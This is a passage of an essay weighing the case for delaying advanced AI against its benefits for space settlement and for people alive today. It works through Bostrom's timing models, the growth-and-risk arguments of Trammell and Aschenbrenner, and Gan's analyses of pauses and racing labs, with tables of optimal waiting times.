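The British cosmologist Martin Rees thinks machines will do most of the settling. In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), he and the astronomer Donald Goldsmith argue that robots can explore space more cheaply and safely than people. Rees would leave human spaceflight to privately funded adventurers who accept high risks. He expects any who settle on Mars to alter their bodies to suit it. He thinks electronic minds, which don't need air or gravity, will eventually spread much further.

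The claim that humanity needs advanced AI to settle space is most convincing for settlement that involves the fewest humans, because machine settlers need machine intelligence by definition. But someone who wants human families to live on Mars would not count a colony of robots as success.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks people should not settle space, at least for the foreseeable future. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that expansion would make human extinction more likely. Anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one toward it, and colonies that grew apart from Earth, politically and perhaps biologically, might become its enemies. He would keep satellites that serve people on Earth and give up colonies. If he is right, the need for advanced AI in distant settlement is no reason to build it. Metzger and colleagues are enthusiasts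 for expansion, but they give him some support when they warn that the first nation to control a self-expanding space industry would have a permanent lead over the rest.

Musk and others answer that a second home would protect humanity from a disaster on Earth. This is a serious reply, but it applies only to a colony that could survive without supplies from Earth. Such a colony would have to make its own medicines and computer chips and raise healthy children. It would probably not be ready in time to help if a disaster happened in the next few decades.

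## The cost and the risk of waiting

Advanced AI may be close to necessary for settling other star systems, but for most goals in energy, climate and nearer space it looks helpful rather than necessary. For those goals, the main drawback of waiting is that the benefits arrive later. How much the delay matters depends on how dangerous AI is, how quickly waiting makes it safer, and whether people who don't exist yet count.

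### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument about delaying space settlement initially favours speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people. If people live for about a century, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for each second of delay. The loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second if settlers could run human minds on computers powered by the stars.

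Nobody has shown that settlement on this scale is possible. If it is, Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should focus on safety rather than on speeding up technology, even though delay would mean fewer such lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

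Suppose the reachable future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. If humanity survives with probability *p* and starts *d* years late, the expected length of its future is

*p* × (1,000,000,000 − *d*)

Raising *p* from 99% to 100% is worth a delay of 10 million years. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!", which includes the risk of anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential.

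The comparison fails if the future is likely to be short. If every later century carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and a cut of one percentage point in today's risk would be worth only about 10 years of delay. So the argument depends on today's danger being temporary, which is called the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to a summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad examined three arguments for the hypothesis and found none convincing. Discounting has a similar effect, since someone who cares 1% less about each successive year would accept only about one year of delay for the same cut in risk.

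The argument also supports delaying AI only if delay lowers total risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists, who consider the long-term future a key moral priority, regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If AI is much safer than they believe, they have less reason to delay it, and perhaps less reason to put existential risk ahead of problems such as poverty.

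### Counting only people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the interests of people who are already alive. On this *person-affecting* view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Speed then matters much more, because people can benefit from superintelligence only if they live to see it.

About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy when

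(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

where *P* is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any *P* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces *P*. Waiting raises life expectancy as long as

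*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Below that level, more people lose their chance of a long life by dying during the wait than gain one because the risk falls. The figures in the table come from Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk is below | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
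| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk starts high and safety research lowers it slowly. If research lowers the risk quickly, a short wait is enough, and if research makes no progress, waiting doesn't make AI safer.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects estimates of the risk. Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023, and Amodei has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". If those were all probabilities of extinction and the risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would range from none for an initial risk of 10% to about three years for an initial risk of 25%.

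The results also depend on how much people value very long lives. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now and 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life today, that limit would rise to 72%. But as Bostrom shows in an appendix, even an infinitely good outcome would not justify an immediate launch at every level of risk, because people could wait for a better chance of reaching it. With the 3% discount rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, an immediate launch would be right only if the risk were below about 34%.

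Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the real system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. He recommends that developers reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This relies on developers being willing to stop just before full deployment, when race models suggest stopping may be hardest.

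The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait, which accounts for much of the apparent urgency in the table. It assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are not yet old. At 0.75%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be slightly shorter, because the death rate rises as the people now alive grow older.

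### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, and that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. He also argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all.

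The objection about consent is strong. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of an AI launch, and Bostrom's own analysis shows that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor gain more from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong argued about the same omission. One said that, by this reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. That overstates the problem, since the simplest model requires a chance of success above 3%, but a society that accepted a 4% chance of very long lives and a 96% chance of extinction would still seem to have made a terrible mistake. Another reader defended the focus on living people by citing a survey in which participants, asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely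 bad. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. In Bostrom's model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen fifth of humanity. But in the second case, the survivors could rebuild and have children.

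### AI as protection against other dangers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. Superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases, if it comes first and goes well. If the other technologies come first, humanity has to survive them without its help and then survive the arrival of superintelligence too.

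Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of extinction and other technologies carry a 5% risk over the next 30 years. Building AI now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting 30 years lowers this to 76% if AI is no safer by then, but raises it to about 90% if the wait cuts AI's risk to 5%. The argument for building AI early therefore fails if waiting reduces the danger from AI by more than it adds from other technologies.

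The argument also fails if AI makes the other dangers worse before it can reduce them. Bostrom acknowledges in his 2026 paper that systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the risk of war. Some protection may not need advanced AI. Better vaccines and early detection of outbreaks would reduce the risk from engineered diseases, and narrow AI can help with both.

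Bostrom's book also distinguishes two kinds of risk. *State risk* builds up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as the risk of nuclear war. *Step risk* comes from making a particular change, such as switching on a much more capable AI. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that moving more slowly adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged unless people use the time to make the step safer.

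### Whether growth shortens the dangerous period

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole. In its simplest model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe, so faster progress reduces the total risk by shortening the time spent at each level. If civilization spends 50 years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.2%, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If it spends 25 years there, the chance is about 4.9%. If it stays there permanently, the chance reaches 50% within 350 years, and catastrophe is almost certain eventually.

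They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. Risk could then rise and later fall as technology advances, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In one of their examples, jumping ten years ahead along this curve raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. If gaining those ten years meant building AI in a way that added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, it would be a net loss.

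These results hold only if protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology speeds up but safety measures arrive on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A race that speeds up AI and neglects safety looks more like this example than like their main model. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

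If the danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them, whether faster development raises the total risk depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Suppose civilization develops twice as fast. If the yearly risk doubles, the total risk stays the same, because civilization faces twice the danger for half the time. If the yearly risk quadruples, the total risk doubles. A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), accepts that rapid growth can raise the total risk in this way, but finds that the safest rate of growth is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

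A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* raised another problem. If the risk is low now and will peak at a high level, stagnation might be better than going through the peak. If stagnation carried a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction and the peak a 50% risk, stagnation would be safer for nearly 7,000 years. Someone who cares about the next few centuries should then prefer stagnation, while someone who cares about the next billion years should prefer to go through the peak, ideally after reducing the risk there.

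### A delay that becomes permanent

A permanent halt to advanced AI could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If only machines can settle other stars, giving them up forever would mean losing nearly all of the billion-year future, even if people lived well on Earth. A 100-year delay would mean losing only a ten-millionth of that future.

Many opponents of AI want to delay it rather than give it up permanently. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among AI's most pessimistic critics, propose a ban with no end date but apparently favor building superintelligence eventually.

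Temporary bans can last longer than their supporters intended. Bostrom expects this risk to be small when a leading company pauses only while it is ahead, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. The risk is greatest under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, since AI development could not continue anywhere else. The people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might their successors.

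To someone who values the long-term future, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters more than the delay itself. If humanity could otherwise have a billion-year future, a 100-year pause with a 1% chance of lasting forever would carry an expected loss of 10 million years from permanence, 100,000 times the loss from the pause itself. But the reduction in AI risk can outweigh even that loss. If a 50-year delay cuts AI risk from 20% to 5% while other dangers add a 5% risk, the delay is worthwhile unless it has more than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent.

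A pause on AI would probably not be permanent, since none of the past cases of restraint has lasted much beyond a few decades, and falling costs would make a ban on AI harder to enforce each year. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is inevitable has even less reason to worry about a permanent pause, because the belief that nobody can stop AI is inconsistent with the fear that a pause might stop it forever.

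### How the best wait depends on ethics and risk

For someone who counts all future people equally, the aim is to maximize the chance that humanity survives both AI and everything else. If a successful superintelligence would remove the other dangers, and those dangers carry a yearly risk *h*, waiting is worthwhile as long as

*P* > *h* / (*h* + *r*)

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studied a similar trade-off and found that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent, and that selfish people could rationally accept more. The table compares the best waiting times if safety research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year.

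| Whose lives count | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with Bostrom's death rate | None | 8 months | 9 years |
| The same, discounting the future by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| People alive now, with today's actual death rate | None | 11 years | 20 years |
| All future people, if other dangers add 1% a year | None | 8 years | 17 years |
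| All future people, if other dangers add 0.1% a year | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |

Concern for future people usually favors a longer wait, but not if other dangers are severe. Some people hold that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happy lives. They would not count settlers who are never born as a loss, so for them neither row about future people applies.

The starting risk matters at least as much as the ethics. If that risk is 50%, every row supports waiting for years, but if it is 5%, only one does. So if the risk is very high, people can decide what to do without settling population ethics.

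Nobody knows whether safety research would lower the risk by 10% a year. Gan examines this problem for a government that wants to promise a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of no more than 12 months. In Gan's main scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months if a lab devotes all its computing power to the research and its productivity matches Gan's central estimate. The government can keep both promises only if the true productivity is at least 57% of that estimate.

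Gan proposes that a lab do only safety research at first, then develop AI along the path it would have followed anyway. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for capability research instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to be sure to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. A year's delay could therefore be very valuable, but if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, even this policy would break one of the promises.

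### "It will happen anyway"

People who accept that AI is dangerous sometimes argue that someone will build it anyway, so they may as well build it themselves. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* describes a similar argument that if economic growth is inevitable and its effect on risk is uncertain, one might as well speed it up. This makes some sense for state risk, because a civilization that has to go through a dangerous period should usually do so quickly, but it fails when hurrying increases the danger.

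Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, when it arrives and how safe it is remain uncertain. Suppose a new company brings superintelligence forward by six months, and superintelligence would immediately end nearly all deaths. The company would save about 31 million lives. Raising the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points would cancel that benefit, since 0.4% of the world's population is also about 31 million people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan's separate paper on competing labs, puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three, so a new lab could easily do far more harm than the earlier arrival would prevent.

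A company can reply that it is more careful than its rivals and will make the outcome safer. That may be true, but the inevitability of AI is not evidence for it. The company would need to show that its safety work outweighs the extra competition.

Another objection is that people who take part in something harmful are complicit even if someone else would have taken their place. A getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could have hired another driver. In a harder example, which the philosopher Bernard Williams gave in 1973, a chemist named George needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that George's own convictions still count, and that he is not simply a means of producing the best result. Many consequentialists would tell him to take the job and work slowly.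 But even on their view, the fact that someone else would take the job excuses George only if he slows the research, and an AI company that tries to win the race speeds up AI development.

Some people reject the premise that advanced AI is inevitable. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He expects the danger to become much harder to dismiss as AI systems become more capable. A developer who sincerely says that others will build AI anyway should support an enforceable agreement for all of them to stop, because the excuse would no longer hold once the others had stopped.
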